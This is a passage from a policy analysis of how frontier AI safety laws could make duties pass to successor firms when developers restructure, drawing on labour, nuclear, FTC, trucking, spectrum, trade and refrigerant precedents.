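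Computing thresholds also go out of date as training methods improve. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the computing power used in training as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for its risk. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI knew of three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's threshold of 10^25 therefore covers about six times as many known models as the American threshold of 10^26. These counts are minimums, because many developers do not publish how much computing power they used.

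A developer can also train a model with less computing power and compensate by using more each time the model answers a question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to answer questions can replace about 99% of the computing power used in training. None of the thresholds above includes the computing power used to answer questions. A duty on whoever runs a model could account for it, but only if the law identified powerful models by something other than their training.

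One alternative is to test what a model can do. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That would probably have included Labs's distilled model. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators narrowed it by replacing this test with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

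The EU lets the Commission change its threshold and designate smaller models that match the most advanced ones. According to CSIS, California considered a weaker version for SB 53 that would have let the attorney general warn the legislature about risky smaller developers, but not regulate them without a new law. Designation is more flexible than a fixed number, but officials can designate a model only if they know it exists. A new company that keeps its training below the threshold and hasn't released anything usually has no duty to tell them.

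## The case for making duties pass to successor firms

Before each of its five moves, Larkfield has a published framework, a record of past incidents and officials who already know it exists. Supporters of a successor rule want all of this to carry over when the company changes. Whoever took over Larkfield's business would take over its safety duties on the same day, and the regulator would hear about the deal before it closed. Officials would only need to ask whether the new firm was carrying on a business that already had the duties, not whether it was large enough, had the right affiliates or had used enough computing power.

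In an ordinary asset sale, the seller's liabilities stay with the seller. Labour law, nuclear licensing and Federal Trade Commission orders each depart from that default in a different way.

### A buyer that knows about the violation

The leading labour case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Golden State Bottling Co., Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1973). The Board, a federal agency that enforces labour law, found that Golden State, a soft-drink bottler in Sacramento, had illegally dismissed a driver-salesman called Baker. It ordered the company and its "successors, and assigns" to reinstate Baker and pay his lost wages. Golden State then sold its bottling and distribution business to All American Beverages, which had not been involved in the dismissal.

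The Board included both companies in a second proceeding to work out the back pay. It found that All American had known about the case when it bought the business. It ordered All American to give Baker his job back and made each company liable for the full back pay, so he could collect from either. The companies disputed the finding, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it and the order.

Justice Brennan wrote for a unanimous Court that such an order aims to restore the situation that would have existed without the violation. Golden State no longer had a bottling business where Baker could work, so an order against the seller alone could have given him only money. The Court considered the burden on the buyer fair because a buyer that knows about a violation can pay less for the business or make the seller promise to cover the cost. The Board must also give the buyer a hearing before holding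 it responsible.

This reasoning fits AI better than most company law does. After Larkfield sells its model weights, it can still pay a fine, but only the buyer can fix a faulty safeguard or find out how customers are using the model.

Courts have applied the rule to other kinds of successor. In the Fifth Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board, Petitioner, v. Fabsteel Company of Louisiana, Respondent* (1979), Fabsteel had taken over from a firm that was obliged to rehire 22 workers who had gone on strike over its unfair practices. The court rejected Fabsteel's argument that the obligation was not its own. A Justice Department brief describes a mining dispute in which the Board held a union local's successor responsible for back pay because the successor knew that the local owed it. An appeals court upheld that decision, with one judge dissenting.

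*Golden State* was about repairing a past violation. A year earlier, in *NLRB v. Burns*, the Court had dealt with a continuing duty. Burns, a security company, won the contract to guard a Lockheed plant and hired 27 of its 42 guards from the previous contractor, with which it had made no deal. The Court held that Burns had to bargain with the guards' union because most of its guards came from the old workforce, but that it didn't have to honour the union's contract with the previous contractor. An AI law that copied *Burns* would make Larkfield's successor publish a framework but wouldn't hold it to the promises in Larkfield's.

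### A licence that needs consent to move

10 CFR 50.80, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation, prohibits anyone from transferring a reactor licence without the NRC's prior written consent. The rule also covers indirect transfers, in which a company keeps its licence but control of the company changes.

The parties apply before the deal closes, identifying the new owner or operator and giving much the same evidence of technical skill and financial strength as a first-time applicant would. The NRC then publishes a notice, and members of the public can comment or ask for a hearing. If the new owner or operator is qualified and the transfer is lawful, the NRC consents, sometimes with conditions. The licence and its terms stay in force throughout, so the reactor's operator is always bound by them.

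In February 2021 the energy company Exelon asked the NRC to approve a plan to spin off its power plants, including its reactors, into a separate company, Constellation. Exelon's shareholders were to receive Constellation's shares, as Larkfield's do in Move B. Under AI laws, two companies split this way would probably have no common controller, and the new one would count as a newcomer. Under the NRC's approach, the change of control itself required approval. The NRC consented in November 2021, and the companies separated the following February.

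The NRC can insist on this because it can withhold a licence, whereas none of the American AI laws requires a licence to train a model. Representative Pramila Jayapal (D-Washington) released a framework in October that comes closer to licensing. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Larkfield Labs would presumably need its own charter from the start, whatever it earned. But Jayapal has not introduced a bill, and her framework does not define an AI company or explain how the restrictions apply to particular corporate structures.

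### An order that follows the company

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, often settles a case with an order that lasts 20 years. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million and accept such an order, after it targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for account security. The order covers Twitter's successors and assigns. It requires a privacy and security programme, which an independent assessor must review every two years.

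Twitter must also send the FTC a sworn notice within 14 days of any change in its structure that may affect compliance. Such changes include mergers, sales, dissolutions and the creation of a subsidiary that does work the order covers. The FTC routinely uses similar terms, including in its 2025 order against the web-hosting company GoDaddy.

Elon Musk bought Twitter five months after the order and merged it into a new company, X Corp., in 2023. Twitter, Inc. no longer existed, but X Corp. still had to comply. It asked a federal court to end or loosen the order, and a judge refused that November. The FTC's chair later told Congress that Musk had directed staff to give outside writers full access to the company's systems, and that long-serving security employees had intervened to limit that access. This is only one case, but it suggests that an inherited duty can affect what employees do after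 a company changes owners.

The FTC's approach has two weaknesses for AI. The notice can arrive two weeks after the deal, although many older FTC orders required it 30 days in advance. And the FTC can impose an order only on a company it accuses of breaking the law, so a developer with a clean record could restructure without giving notice.

Simply adding the phrase "successors and assigns" to an AI statute would also leave judges to decide who counts as a successor. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the Supreme Court explained that these words in an order do not by themselves bind every later owner. A court still has to look at how the new firm relates to the old one, for example whether it is the same business in disguise.

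### What the AI texts contain

The operative provisions of New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature amended it, don't contain the words "successor" or "assign". The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, mentions successors and assigns only in its section on emergency orders. Both texts mention a developer's "predecessor" only in their rules on listing former owners. Neither defines the word or imposes any duty on a firm for being another firm's successor.

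The New York text and the federal bill both require a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when a frontier model changes hands, but neither guarantees that officials will be warned before the deal closes. New York sets no number of days for the renewal, and the federal bill's deadline is the date of the transfer. Neither text lets officials delay or block the deal.

They might not learn from the renewed statement who bought the model. Both texts require the statement to give the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but neither requires it to name the buyer of a model. New York can fix this without new legislation, because its statement must contain whatever the responsible office requires, and the office could ask for the buyer's name and a copy of the sale contract. It could also clarify what counts as a transfer of ownership. Otherwise, Larkfield might keep legal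 title to the model, give another firm a permanent, exclusive licence to run it, and argue that ownership had not changed.

A sale of the developer itself is easier to see, at least while Larkfield is private, because the company has to file again if a new 5% owner is a material change to its statement. Both governments would publish a list of the large developers that have filed. A buyer could check the list to see whether the developer was regulated, which would make it harder for the buyer to deny having known about the duties.

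A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement, which makes the filing requirement a little like a licence, but neither text gives officials grounds to reject a complete statement. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached terms to OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation, but their power to do so came from charity law.

The federal bill's emergency orders go much further. An order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and helped them carry on the prohibited work. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. Larkfield could not escape by selling the weights to a new company or having Labs distil the model. A person who deliberately violated an order could go to prison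 for up to 10 years.

But a provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and a final one lasts 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce makes a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill already contains a successor rule that follows both the business and the model, but it applies the rule to the rarest situation it covers and not to the annual audit.

### Which facts make a firm a successor

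Acquiring a frontier model's weights is the best evidence that a firm should inherit the developer's safety duties. If the firm also has the right to use or release the model, it takes on the risk, and the duties would serve little purpose if they applied only to the seller. The rule should also cover a firm that buys a copy, in which case both the buyer and the seller would have duties.

Staff are harder to use as a test, because people are free to leave. Suppose a dozen of the 300 employees in Larkfield's training unit resign to found Marlow. Everyone at Marlow on its first day came from Larkfield, so a test based only on the new firm's workforce, as part of the *Burns* test is, would make Marlow a successor. The same would be true of almost any start-up that former colleagues founded together. An AI rule should instead measure the share of the old unit's staff who moved, which here is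 only 4%, and count staff only when they move under an arrangement between the two firms.

Customers matter mainly for incident reporting, because if Larkfield's customers move to a new company and keep using the same model, that company will be the first to hear when something goes wrong. Premises matter in labour cases because workers often do the same job in the same building, but they are little help in assessing an AI developer, which may rent computers in several states alongside its competitors.

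A legislature could combine these facts in a two-part definition. A firm would be a successor if it acquired the weights of a frontier model together with the right to use or release it. It would also be a successor if it acquired, in one deal or several connected ones, most of the staff and the training code of a unit that had built such a model. Shared customers, premises or managers, or a similar name, could help settle doubtful cases, much as they do when trucking regulators decide whether a carrier has re-formed under a new name.

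The second part would cover Larkfield Labs, which gets the researchers and the code in Move B but not the old model. Labs would be a successor from the day of the spin-off, even if thousands of unconnected shareholders owned it.

### What passes, and for how long

The duties don't all need to go to the same place. A legislature could divide them like this:

| Duty | Who has it after the change | When it ends |
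|---|---|---|
| Follow the safety framework | Successor | When it publishes a replacement and justifies the changes |
| Report new incidents | Every firm that runs the model or supplies it | When no customer still uses that firm's version |
| Keep incident and audit records | Seller and successor | Five years after the model leaves service |
| Answer open investigations | Seller and successor | When the regulator closes the case |
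| Pay for old violations | Seller first, then successor up to the price it paid | When someone pays |

The first row shows that a successor rule can add little to a weak framework. A successor could take over Larkfield's commitments and weaken them the next day, as long as it published a justification, just as Larkfield could. A legislature that wanted more could require a successor to get the regulator's agreement before weakening the framework in its first six months. That would go beyond *Burns*, where the old contract did not bind the new employer at all.

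A successor would also need to keep the seller's status as a large developer for a fixed period. Otherwise, the framework and audit duties would lapse because the successor's revenue would be too low. Labs would need 18 months of inherited status before its own revenue made it large, or 30 months if it delayed its model's release until October 2028. A 36-month period would cover both cases and match the federal bill's look-back period. After that, a firm that really had become small could leave the large tier.

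The ruling in *Golden State* depended on the buyer's knowledge. Any buyer can find a published framework or an entry on a public list, so an AI rule could presume that the buyer knew about them. The seller should have to disclose confidential incident reports and investigations before the sale. If the seller misleads the buyer, the buyer should owe the continuing duties but not the old penalties.

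### Moves A, C and E under a successor rule

In Move A, Marlow has no duties as a successor. It has no weights or code from Larkfield and only 4% of the training unit, and the two firms have no arrangement. The result is the same as if Marlow were judged on its own, which is what defenders of ordinary departures want. Marlow would be a successor if a founder had copied the training code with Larkfield's agreement and 170 more colleagues had followed under a hiring deal. It would then have 182 of the unit's 300 staff and would have to follow a framework before it had trained anything. If the founder had stolen the code, Larkfield could sue over its trade secrets, but the safety duties would not pass to Marlow because there would be no deal between the firms.

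The rule helps most with Move C. Suppose Corran, which has $300 million in revenue and has never trained a model above the threshold, agrees to buy Larkfield's weights for $300 million. Thirty days before closing, the parties notify the regulator of the sale, identify the buyer and hand over a plan for securing the weights during the transfer. Corran has the framework, audit and reporting duties from the first day. If the model causes a disaster the next week, Corran has to report it within 72 hours. Larkfield has to report it too if it still supplies a copy of the model.

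Larkfield might also owe New York $4 million for two old violations. Under the table above, the state would collect from Larkfield first and could turn to Corran if Larkfield didn't pay. Corran's lawyers would probably keep $4 million of the price in a separate account until Larkfield settled the fines.

In Move E, a sister company that took over Larkfield's business would be a successor under either part of the definition, so leaving Larkfield as a shell would not free the business from its duties. Adding a holding company is different because Larkfield keeps its business and its duties. If a nuclear licensee did the same, the NRC would still have to consider whether control of the licence had passed to the new parent. An AI regulator with only a notice rule would learn that Larkfield Holdings existed and could ask whether its board now made the release decisions, but it would need one of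 the group rules to make that board follow the framework.

If the owners close Larkfield and nobody takes over the business, there is no successor. A nuclear operator has to set aside money for cleanup while its reactor is running, and after shutting it down stays responsible for the site until the NRC ends its licence. A much smaller version of these rules could work for AI. Before dissolving, Larkfield would have to account for every copy of the weights that it controlled, deposit its incident and audit records with the state, and pay someone to receive reports for as long as customers had copies. The company registry could refuse to complete the dissolution until the safety regulator confirmed that this had happened.

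### Failing firms and rescue buyers

The main objection is that inherited duties reduce what a buyer will pay, which hurts most when a developer is failing. Suppose the developer's model weights are worth $200 million to a buyer, and three years of framework and audit duties cost $30 million. A firm without a compliance team would offer no more than $170 million, and the developer's creditors would lose the difference.

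Part of that loss is hard to object to, because the failing developer already had these duties and a buyer that could shed them would be paying creditors for an escape from safety law. But a successor rule would also hurt competition by giving the largest companies an advantage in buying the models of failed rivals. An established developer already has a framework and an auditor, so it might be able to offer close to the full $200 million.

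Unknown liabilities could deter buyers more than known costs. A buyer can budget $10 million a year for compliance, but it can't easily put a price on harm that old copies of the model may already have caused. This is a good reason to pass on the continuing duties in full but limit the buyer's liability for past harm.

When General Motors was rescued in 2009, a new company bought most of the old one's business out of bankruptcy. The court's order protected the new company from most claims over earlier accidents, but the new company agreed to carry out the federal recall and defect-reporting duties for cars the old one had built. In 2014 it recalled about 2.6 million of those cars over a faulty ignition switch, and regulators fined it $35 million for reporting the defect late. In 2016 an appeals court held that the sale order could not block certain claims by car owners who had not received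 proper notice of the sale. The case shows that a buyer can take on safety duties in a rescue and that regulators can enforce them years later. It is weaker evidence about private buyers, because the US government financed the purchase.

Requiring a regulator's consent could also take too long. The NRC took about nine months to review Exelon's spin-off, and a failing AI developer might have only enough cash for six weeks. Its security could also get worse during the wait, since guards and engineers leave when a company stops paying them. Requiring notice and a short waiting period would work better here than requiring consent. American merger law already makes the parties to large deals wait, usually for 30 days but only 15 when the seller is in bankruptcy. An AI regulator could use the same periods and let a buyer take custody of the weights immediately, as long as the buyer did not release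 or retrain the model until the period ended.

Some buyers would still withdraw, and the next bidder might care less about security. The failing developer might also publish the weights for free. A regulator could reduce these risks if it could waive old penalties for a buyer that accepted the continuing duties. The state would lose a few million dollars in fines, but the model would go to a company required to guard it.

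## Do firms really form new companies to escape rules? Evidence from trucking, spectrum, trade and refrigerants

The value of a successor rule, or any other rule against restructuring, depends partly on how often firms would otherwise form new companies to escape their obligations. California's AI law has been in force for only eleven months, too short to tell. Regulators in other fields have dealt with the problem for much longer, and there is a good record of what firms did in American trucking, spectrum auctions and import duties, and in the European refrigerant market.

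These cases can't show how common evasion is in general. Auditors and courts examined them because somebody suspected abuse, and people rarely write reports about exemptions that newcomers use honestly. The cases are better evidence about which features of a rule make a new company worth forming.

### Trucking companies that start again

A trucking or bus company that works across state lines must register with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which gives it a number and records its inspections, crashes and fines under that number. A company with a bad record can register again under another name and get a new number with no history. The industry calls such firms chameleon carriers.

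In August 2008 a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 passengers. FMCSA had ordered its operator out of service two months earlier. The operator had applied for authority under a new identity and was carrying passengers while the application was pending.

At the time, FMCSA had no process for spotting such applications. An operator could apply online with the same name, address, phone number and officers as its old company and still get approval. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 20 bus companies in 2009 that were probably old ones under new names. One in California still had the old company's brochures on its shop counter. FMCSA had shut down the old company for not paying a fine of about $5,000.

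The most careful measurement is in GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012). GAO took about 326,000 carriers that registered from 2005 to 2010 and compared their details with those of every carrier registered since 1974. It said a new carrier had "chameleon attributes" if it met two conditions:

- **Match:** its name, address, phone number, officers or other details were close enough to an older carrier's.
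- **Motive:** the older carrier had something to escape, such as a severe crash, a fine or an out-of-service order.

One applicant from 2008 matched an older carrier on six details, including its address and tax number, but GAO left it out because the older carrier had no such motive.

In all, 5,640 new carriers (1.7%) met both conditions. The yearly number rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010. Most of that increase came from growth in applications, because the share rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%.

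GAO did not claim that all of these firms were chameleons. Unrelated carriers sometimes choose the same name, and owners re-register after a divorce or a move. To test the method, GAO checked older carriers and found that those with a motive were roughly twice as likely to match a new applicant as those without one. The method was therefore detecting more than coincidence, but the result also implies that many matches were innocent. If carriers with a motive would otherwise have matched as often as the rest, about half of the 5,640 were probably innocent, and real chameleons made up a little under 1% of new carriers. But the method also misses operators who change every detail.

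By the end of 2010, 18% of the firms GAO flagged had been in a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of other new carriers. The flagged firms' crashes killed 217 people. The comparison doesn't adjust for how far each carrier drove, and it includes applicants that never put a truck on the road, so some of the gap may reflect mileage. Still, it suggests that an old safety record helps predict a new company's performance, and inspectors lose that information when a carrier gets a new number.

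### How regulators tried to stop them

After the Sherman crash, FMCSA began vetting every application from bus companies that carry paying passengers, and it added household movers in April 2009. A team of six compared each application with agency records, state company filings and the applicant's website. By May 2011 it had vetted 5,777 applications and rejected 1,408, and applicants had withdrawn another 594. Some of the rejected firms were simply unfit or had not answered questions.

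Another 527 movers changed their applications and registered as freight carriers, which FMCSA didn't vet. Officials suspected that some did so to avoid vetting. Freight carriers made up 94% of the firms with chameleon attributes, but FMCSA didn't vet them until February 2016, according to GAO.

Stopping a chameleon that was already on the road was much harder. FMCSA had to prove that the new company was the legal successor of the old one, and after a 2010 decision left the correct test unclear, its lawyers gathered evidence to satisfy both federal and state standards. The state standards varied widely:

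- **Texas:** the new company was liable only if it had clearly accepted the old one's liabilities.
- **New York:** the old carrier had to stop operating before the new one started.
- **Florida:** the same officers, directors and shareholders had to be involved in both, so an operator could put a spouse's name on the new company.

In FMCSA's southern region, cases that had taken three to six weeks now took six to twelve months. Even a successful case might achieve little, because the fine for a first offence of evading the rules was $200 to $500 and an application for operating authority cost $300. FMCSA had specialist lawyers and a documented history for each old carrier, yet state successor law still slowed it down, which is fairly direct evidence against relying on general company law to deal with restructuring.

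FMCSA's *Amendment to Agency Rules of Practice* (April 2012) set a single test for identifying reincarnated and affiliated carriers. A carrier is "reincarnated" if there is "substantial continuity" between it and an older carrier, so that it merely continues the older one. Two carriers are affiliates if they have common ownership or control. Officials can consider 13 factors, including the new company's purpose, the old one's safety history, the price paid for any assets, and whether the two share owners, managers, drivers, vehicles, insurance or customers.

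If officials find that a carrier used a new identity or an affiliate to avoid an order, a legal requirement, a penalty or a bad record, they can shut it down. They can also merge the two companies' records, so that the old company's history appears under the new company's number. An order to do either takes effect after 21 days unless the carrier asks for a review within 15 days. A request suspends the order until the review is over, although officials can ask to have the suspension lifted.

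Most of the 13 factors would apply to Larkfield Labs, the company that Larkfield spins off in Move B. On its first day, Labs has the same owners as Larkfield, many of the same staff, and customers waiting to switch. Marlow, the start-up that Larkfield's former researchers founded, is connected to Larkfield only through a few former employees. But under a rule like FMCSA's, the state would also have to show that Larkfield created Labs to avoid a duty, and Larkfield could probably give a genuine financial reason for the spin-off.

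FMCSA meant to use the rule only in flagrant cases and expected it to affect fewer than 50 carriers a year, a small fraction of the 1,136 suspicious applicants that GAO had counted in 2010. A few weeks later, Congress strengthened the underlying statute by barring carriers from using common ownership or control to evade safety rules, according to the law firm Benesch. A related regulation on repeat offenders, quoted in eCFR's *§ 385.1003 Definitions*, also covers carriers with a "common familial relationship", which addresses cases like the spouse in Florida.

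None of this ended the practice. On 19 May 2026 the Department of Transportation opened Motus, a new registration system. The old system required only an email address, a name and a physical address, according to the department's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026). Motus checks applicants' identity documents, scans their faces and verifies that their businesses exist. The department estimates that fraudulent carriers hold several thousand suspicious registration numbers. In February, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that one person could get 100 numbers, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Rule Proposals Target Chameleon Carriers, CDL Training*.

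Congress is considering further changes. The House has added the SAFE Act to its transport package, which would create a screening tool for chameleon carriers and order a new GAO study (Betham, *Federal legislation cracks down on chameleon carriers*, 2026). A separate bill, the REVOKE Act, would let the transportation secretary deactivate some registration numbers immediately (FleetOwner, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*, 2026). FMCSA's proposals on new carriers and safety fitness were due in November (Land Line, *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?*, 2026).

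It is hard to tell how much the earlier fixes achieved, because the department was promoting a replacement when it described the old system as failing, and its estimate of several thousand suspicious numbers isn't comparable with GAO's yearly counts. But for 14 years officials had had the power to merge records, and for 10 they had screened freight carriers, while applicants could still register without proving who they were. A good legal test for successors is of limited use if officials can't identify the firms it should apply to.

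### Two very small bidders

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use radio frequencies and offers small firms a discount so that large telephone companies don't win everything. In the auction that began in late 2014, a bidder qualified for 25% off if its revenue had averaged no more than $15 million a year over the previous three years. The FCC also counted towards that limit the revenue of any company that controlled the bidder, whether formally or in practice.

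Two new firms, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, won 43.5% of the licences with bids of $13.3 billion. As Judge Millett (2022) recounts in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, they had formed just in time to apply and had no officers or directors and almost no revenue. DISH Network, a telecommunications company with average annual revenue above $13 billion, held 85% of each firm and financed about 98% of their winning bids. Both firms nevertheless described DISH's stakes as non-controlling. They claimed discounts of about $3.3 billion ($1.9 billion for Northstar and $1.4 billion for SNR), according to Next TV's *Court Won't Reverse FCC Call That Dish Controlled AWS-3 Bidders*.

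The FCC used a test from a 1963 decision, *Intermountain Microwave*, to decide whether DISH controlled the firms in practice. Under that test, control depends on who uses the facilities, runs daily operations, sets policy, hires and dismisses staff, pays the bills and receives the profits. The FCC found that DISH controlled both firms in all six ways. DISH had agreed to build and manage their networks, and neither firm could pay an employee more than $200,000 a year without its permission. The two firms had also coordinated their bids with DISH instead of competing.

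The FCC also looked at how the owners could get their money out. Five years after getting the licences, each firm would have one 30-day window to sell itself to DISH at a guaranteed profit. A firm could decline, but it would then go bankrupt, because billions of dollars of debt would come due within two years and it would have far too little revenue to pay. DISH could also stop the firms' managers from selling their shares to anyone else for ten years.

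In August 2015 the FCC refused the discounts. According to Wireless Estimator's *D.C. Circuit will not reverse FCC's ruling*, the firms paid full price for some licences and defaulted on 197 others, which cost them hundreds of millions of dollars in interim penalties. A federal appeals court agreed in 2017 that DISH controlled the firms, but it ruled that the FCC should have given them a chance to change their contracts.

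The two firms made some changes, but the FCC refused them the discounts again in 2020. By then Northstar had borrowed almost $2 billion more from DISH, according to a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation. DISH's chairman called the 2020 decision a setback for an emerging competitor and said the FCC had turned down requests to meet, according to RCR Wireless News' *Dish-backed firms lose $3.3 billion in bidding credits, FCC confirms*. He had some reason to complain about the process, since FCC staff had previously accepted small bidders that their investors closely supervised. But the RCR article also reports that the two firms had used the discounts to outbid real local providers in states such as Nebraska and Vermont. In June 2022 the appeals court upheld the second refusal.

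The dispute lasted seven years, but the firms didn't get the discount in the meantime. Before the auction, bidders had to certify that they qualified and commit to paying the full price if they turned out not to. The FCC checked the details before it reduced anyone's bill. Under state AI laws, by contrast, if Labs considers itself independent and small, it doesn't publish a framework, and a seven-year dispute over that claim would leave it without one for up to seven years.

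In July 2015 the FCC also capped the discount at $150 million per small business for its next major auction. A bidder with a 25% discount reaches that cap at $600 million in bids. A large company could still back a small one, but it would gain far less than $3.3 billion. Officials can apply the cap without proving who controls whom, so it is a useful second defence when the control test is slow.

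### New exporters and vanishing importers

The United States charges anti-dumping duties on goods that foreign companies sell there at unfairly low prices, and countervailing duties on goods that foreign governments subsidise. Importers pay an estimated amount when the goods arrive. The Commerce Department works out the final rate later, sometimes after several years, and the customs agency bills the importer for any difference.

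By May 2015, customs had failed to collect about $2.3 billion in such duties on goods that arrived from 2001 to 2014 and didn't expect to recover most of the money, according to GAO's *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2016). Most importers had paid their bills. Only 20 importers owed about half of the debt, and most of those had stopped importing before they received their first bill.

Part of the problem was a procedure called a new shipper review. An exporter could ask for its own duty rate if it had not sold the product to the United States during the original investigation and was not affiliated with any exporter that had. This was reasonable, because a new exporter might otherwise face a very high catch-all rate because of other companies' behavior. But the Commerce Department could set the new rate based on a single shipment. GAO explains that an exporter could deliberately price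 that shipment high and receive a rate close to zero.

Suppose the catch-all duty rate is 100%. A new exporter sells one small shipment at a high price and gets a rate of 0%. An importer then brings in $10 million of the exporter's goods at dumped prices and pays no duty. Two years later the Commerce Department sets a final rate of 100%, and the importer owes $10 million. By then the importer has closed and its owners have started another company.

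While the review was still under way, importers could post a bond, which is an insurer's promise to pay, instead of a cash deposit. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Remedies* cites a GAO estimate that abuse of this privilege accounted for about 40% of uncollected duties from 2001 to 2007. GAO's *Agencies Believe Strengthening International Agreements to Improve Collection* records that in March 2008 GAO had put the uncollected total at over $600 million, so the abuse probably cost around $250 million.

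Congress suspended the bonding privilege from April 2006 to June 2009 and abolished it in a 2016 trade enforcement law, which also required the Commerce Department to check whether a new exporter's sales were genuine. In US Trade Monitor's *GAO Report Reveals Deficiencies in Process for Collecting Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2019), trade lawyers wrote that such changes had "largely addressed" the loophole, which may be right, but they gave no figures.

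The total debt is a poor measure of whether removing the bonding privilege worked. According to GAO, the debt passed $1 billion by 2011 and more than doubled by 2015, although Congress had suspended the privilege for three of the earlier years. Some of the later debt came from old shipments that were billed late. Some had nothing to do with new exporters. GAO had also blamed the long wait for final rates, small standard bonds and the minimal information that customs required from importers. Ending the privilege could make new exporters pay cash up front, but it couldn't stop an importer with an established supplier from closing before its bill arrived.

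The cash deposit is the most useful part of this case for AI law. The government holds the money while it decides whether the newcomer deserves a lower rate, then refunds any excess. An AI law could similarly reverse its default, so that a firm starting a frontier training run owed the heavier duties until it showed that it was small and independent. For Marlow this might mean a few weeks of questions before its first run, while Labs would have to keep a framework in place as it argued for lighter duties.

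### Refrigerant quotas for newcomers

Refrigerators and air conditioners use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that warm the climate. A 2014 European Union regulation limits how much of these gases companies can put on the market and lowers the limit every few years. Companies received their quotas for free. At first, 89% of the quota went to established suppliers based on their past sales. The other 11%, plus anything left over, went into a reserve for firms that asked for more, including newcomers.

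A newcomer only had to register and declare how much it wanted. When requests exceeded the reserve, each newcomer's share depended heavily on how many firms had applied. Suppose 100 newcomers each get 1% of a reserve. If one trader registers nine more companies, there are 109 applicants, and the trader's ten companies together get about 9.2%. The other newcomers' shares each fall from 1% to about 0.92%.

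The incentive to form extra companies grew when the EU cut the overall limit by about a third in 2018 and HFC prices rose several-fold. The number of newcomers with quotas rose past a thousand. Higher prices would have attracted genuine traders too, so the increase doesn't show how many of the new firms were related. It is much weaker evidence of the scale of the problem than GAO's study of trucking.

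In April 2019 the European Commission responded with a rule that treats companies with the same beneficial owner as one applicant. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if someone else is named on paper. The trader's ten companies in the example above would again share a single 1%, unless the trader had put some of them in the names of relatives or friends.

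The EU's 2024 regulation kept the beneficial owner rule and introduced a charge of €3 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent for quotas. It also required newcomers to have three years' experience of trading chemicals or servicing equipment. These changes make it more expensive to hold quotas and harder to set up an eligible company. Because several changes came close together, it is hard to tell how much the beneficial owner rule achieved by itself.

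The rule works well against one person with many companies, but it would do little about Labs if Larkfield were widely held. European money-laundering law generally treats a stake above 25% as a sign of beneficial ownership, and Larkfield's largest shareholder might have only 8%. The rule would be more useful for adding up computing power. The state AI laws combine affiliates' revenue but not the computing power they use for training, so an owner could try to divide one training run among several small companies. Counting all companies with the same beneficial owner as one developer would stop that.

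### Why a new company was worth forming

| | What a usable new company needed | What its owners gained | When officials checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking | A new registration, plus the old trucks and drivers | A clean safety record | For freight carriers before 2016, usually after they had started work |
| Spectrum | A large investor and complex contracts | $3.3 billion in discounts, if the claim had succeeded | After the auction but before granting the discount |
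| Import duties | One high-priced shipment | A duty rate as low as 0% | Often years later, when the final bill was due |
| Refrigerants before 2019 | A registration and a declaration | Another share of the reserve | At registration, but not for common owners |
| Frontier AI under state law | For a spin-off, a registration and assets the group already has | No framework or audit for 18 months or more | No routine check of a claim to be small |

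Forming a company was cheap in all these industries, and it is just as cheap in AI. But frontier AI looks different because the company also needs researchers, data and computers. At the rough price used earlier, a single run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so nobody will set up a hundred frontier developers the way one person could get a hundred trucking numbers.

Marlow does face that expense, because it has to raise the money and build everything itself. The expense is no barrier in Move B, because Larkfield has already paid for what Labs needs. The chameleon carriers were likewise cheap to start because their owners already had the buses. So the cost of building a frontier developer makes evasion by unconnected newcomers unlikely, but it does little to prevent evasion by the existing large firms, which have heavy duties to escape.

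Frontier AI has far fewer firms to monitor than trucking. GAO needed an algorithm to find suspicious carriers among tens of thousands of applicants a year. An official could list the known frontier AI developers on one page, and journalists would probably report a spin-off from any of them within hours, so face scans and address matching would add little. The weak point in AI law is that officials might know exactly who had founded Labs and why, and still have no power to demand a framework from it, because the statute automatically treats a firm as small if it had too little revenue the year before.

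Officials may also overlook some AI developers. A laboratory that uses its models only internally may attract little attention, and one that trains below the computing threshold does not have to report. If the cost of a 10^26 run fell from $140 million to $14 million, many more firms could afford one, and officials would find it harder to identify them all.

The potential gain is smaller in AI for now. If compliance costs Larkfield $10 million a year, it would take 330 years of savings to match the discount that Northstar and SNR claimed. A large reorganisation would also cost millions in legal and tax advice. Under the current state laws, few boards would approve one only to escape the framework and audit, though boards already planning a deal might choose a version that avoids them. The federal bill's much larger fines would give companies more reason to restructure.

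The trucking rate of 1.7% is a poor guide to AI because there are so few frontier developers. If there were 20, the rate would imply less than one evader. The spectrum case better shows how much a few evaders can do, because two of the 70 qualified bidders won nearly half the licences. If one leading AI developer moved its training into an exempt company, the law might no longer cover a large part of the activity it was written for, even if every other developer complied.

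### Borrowing the repairs

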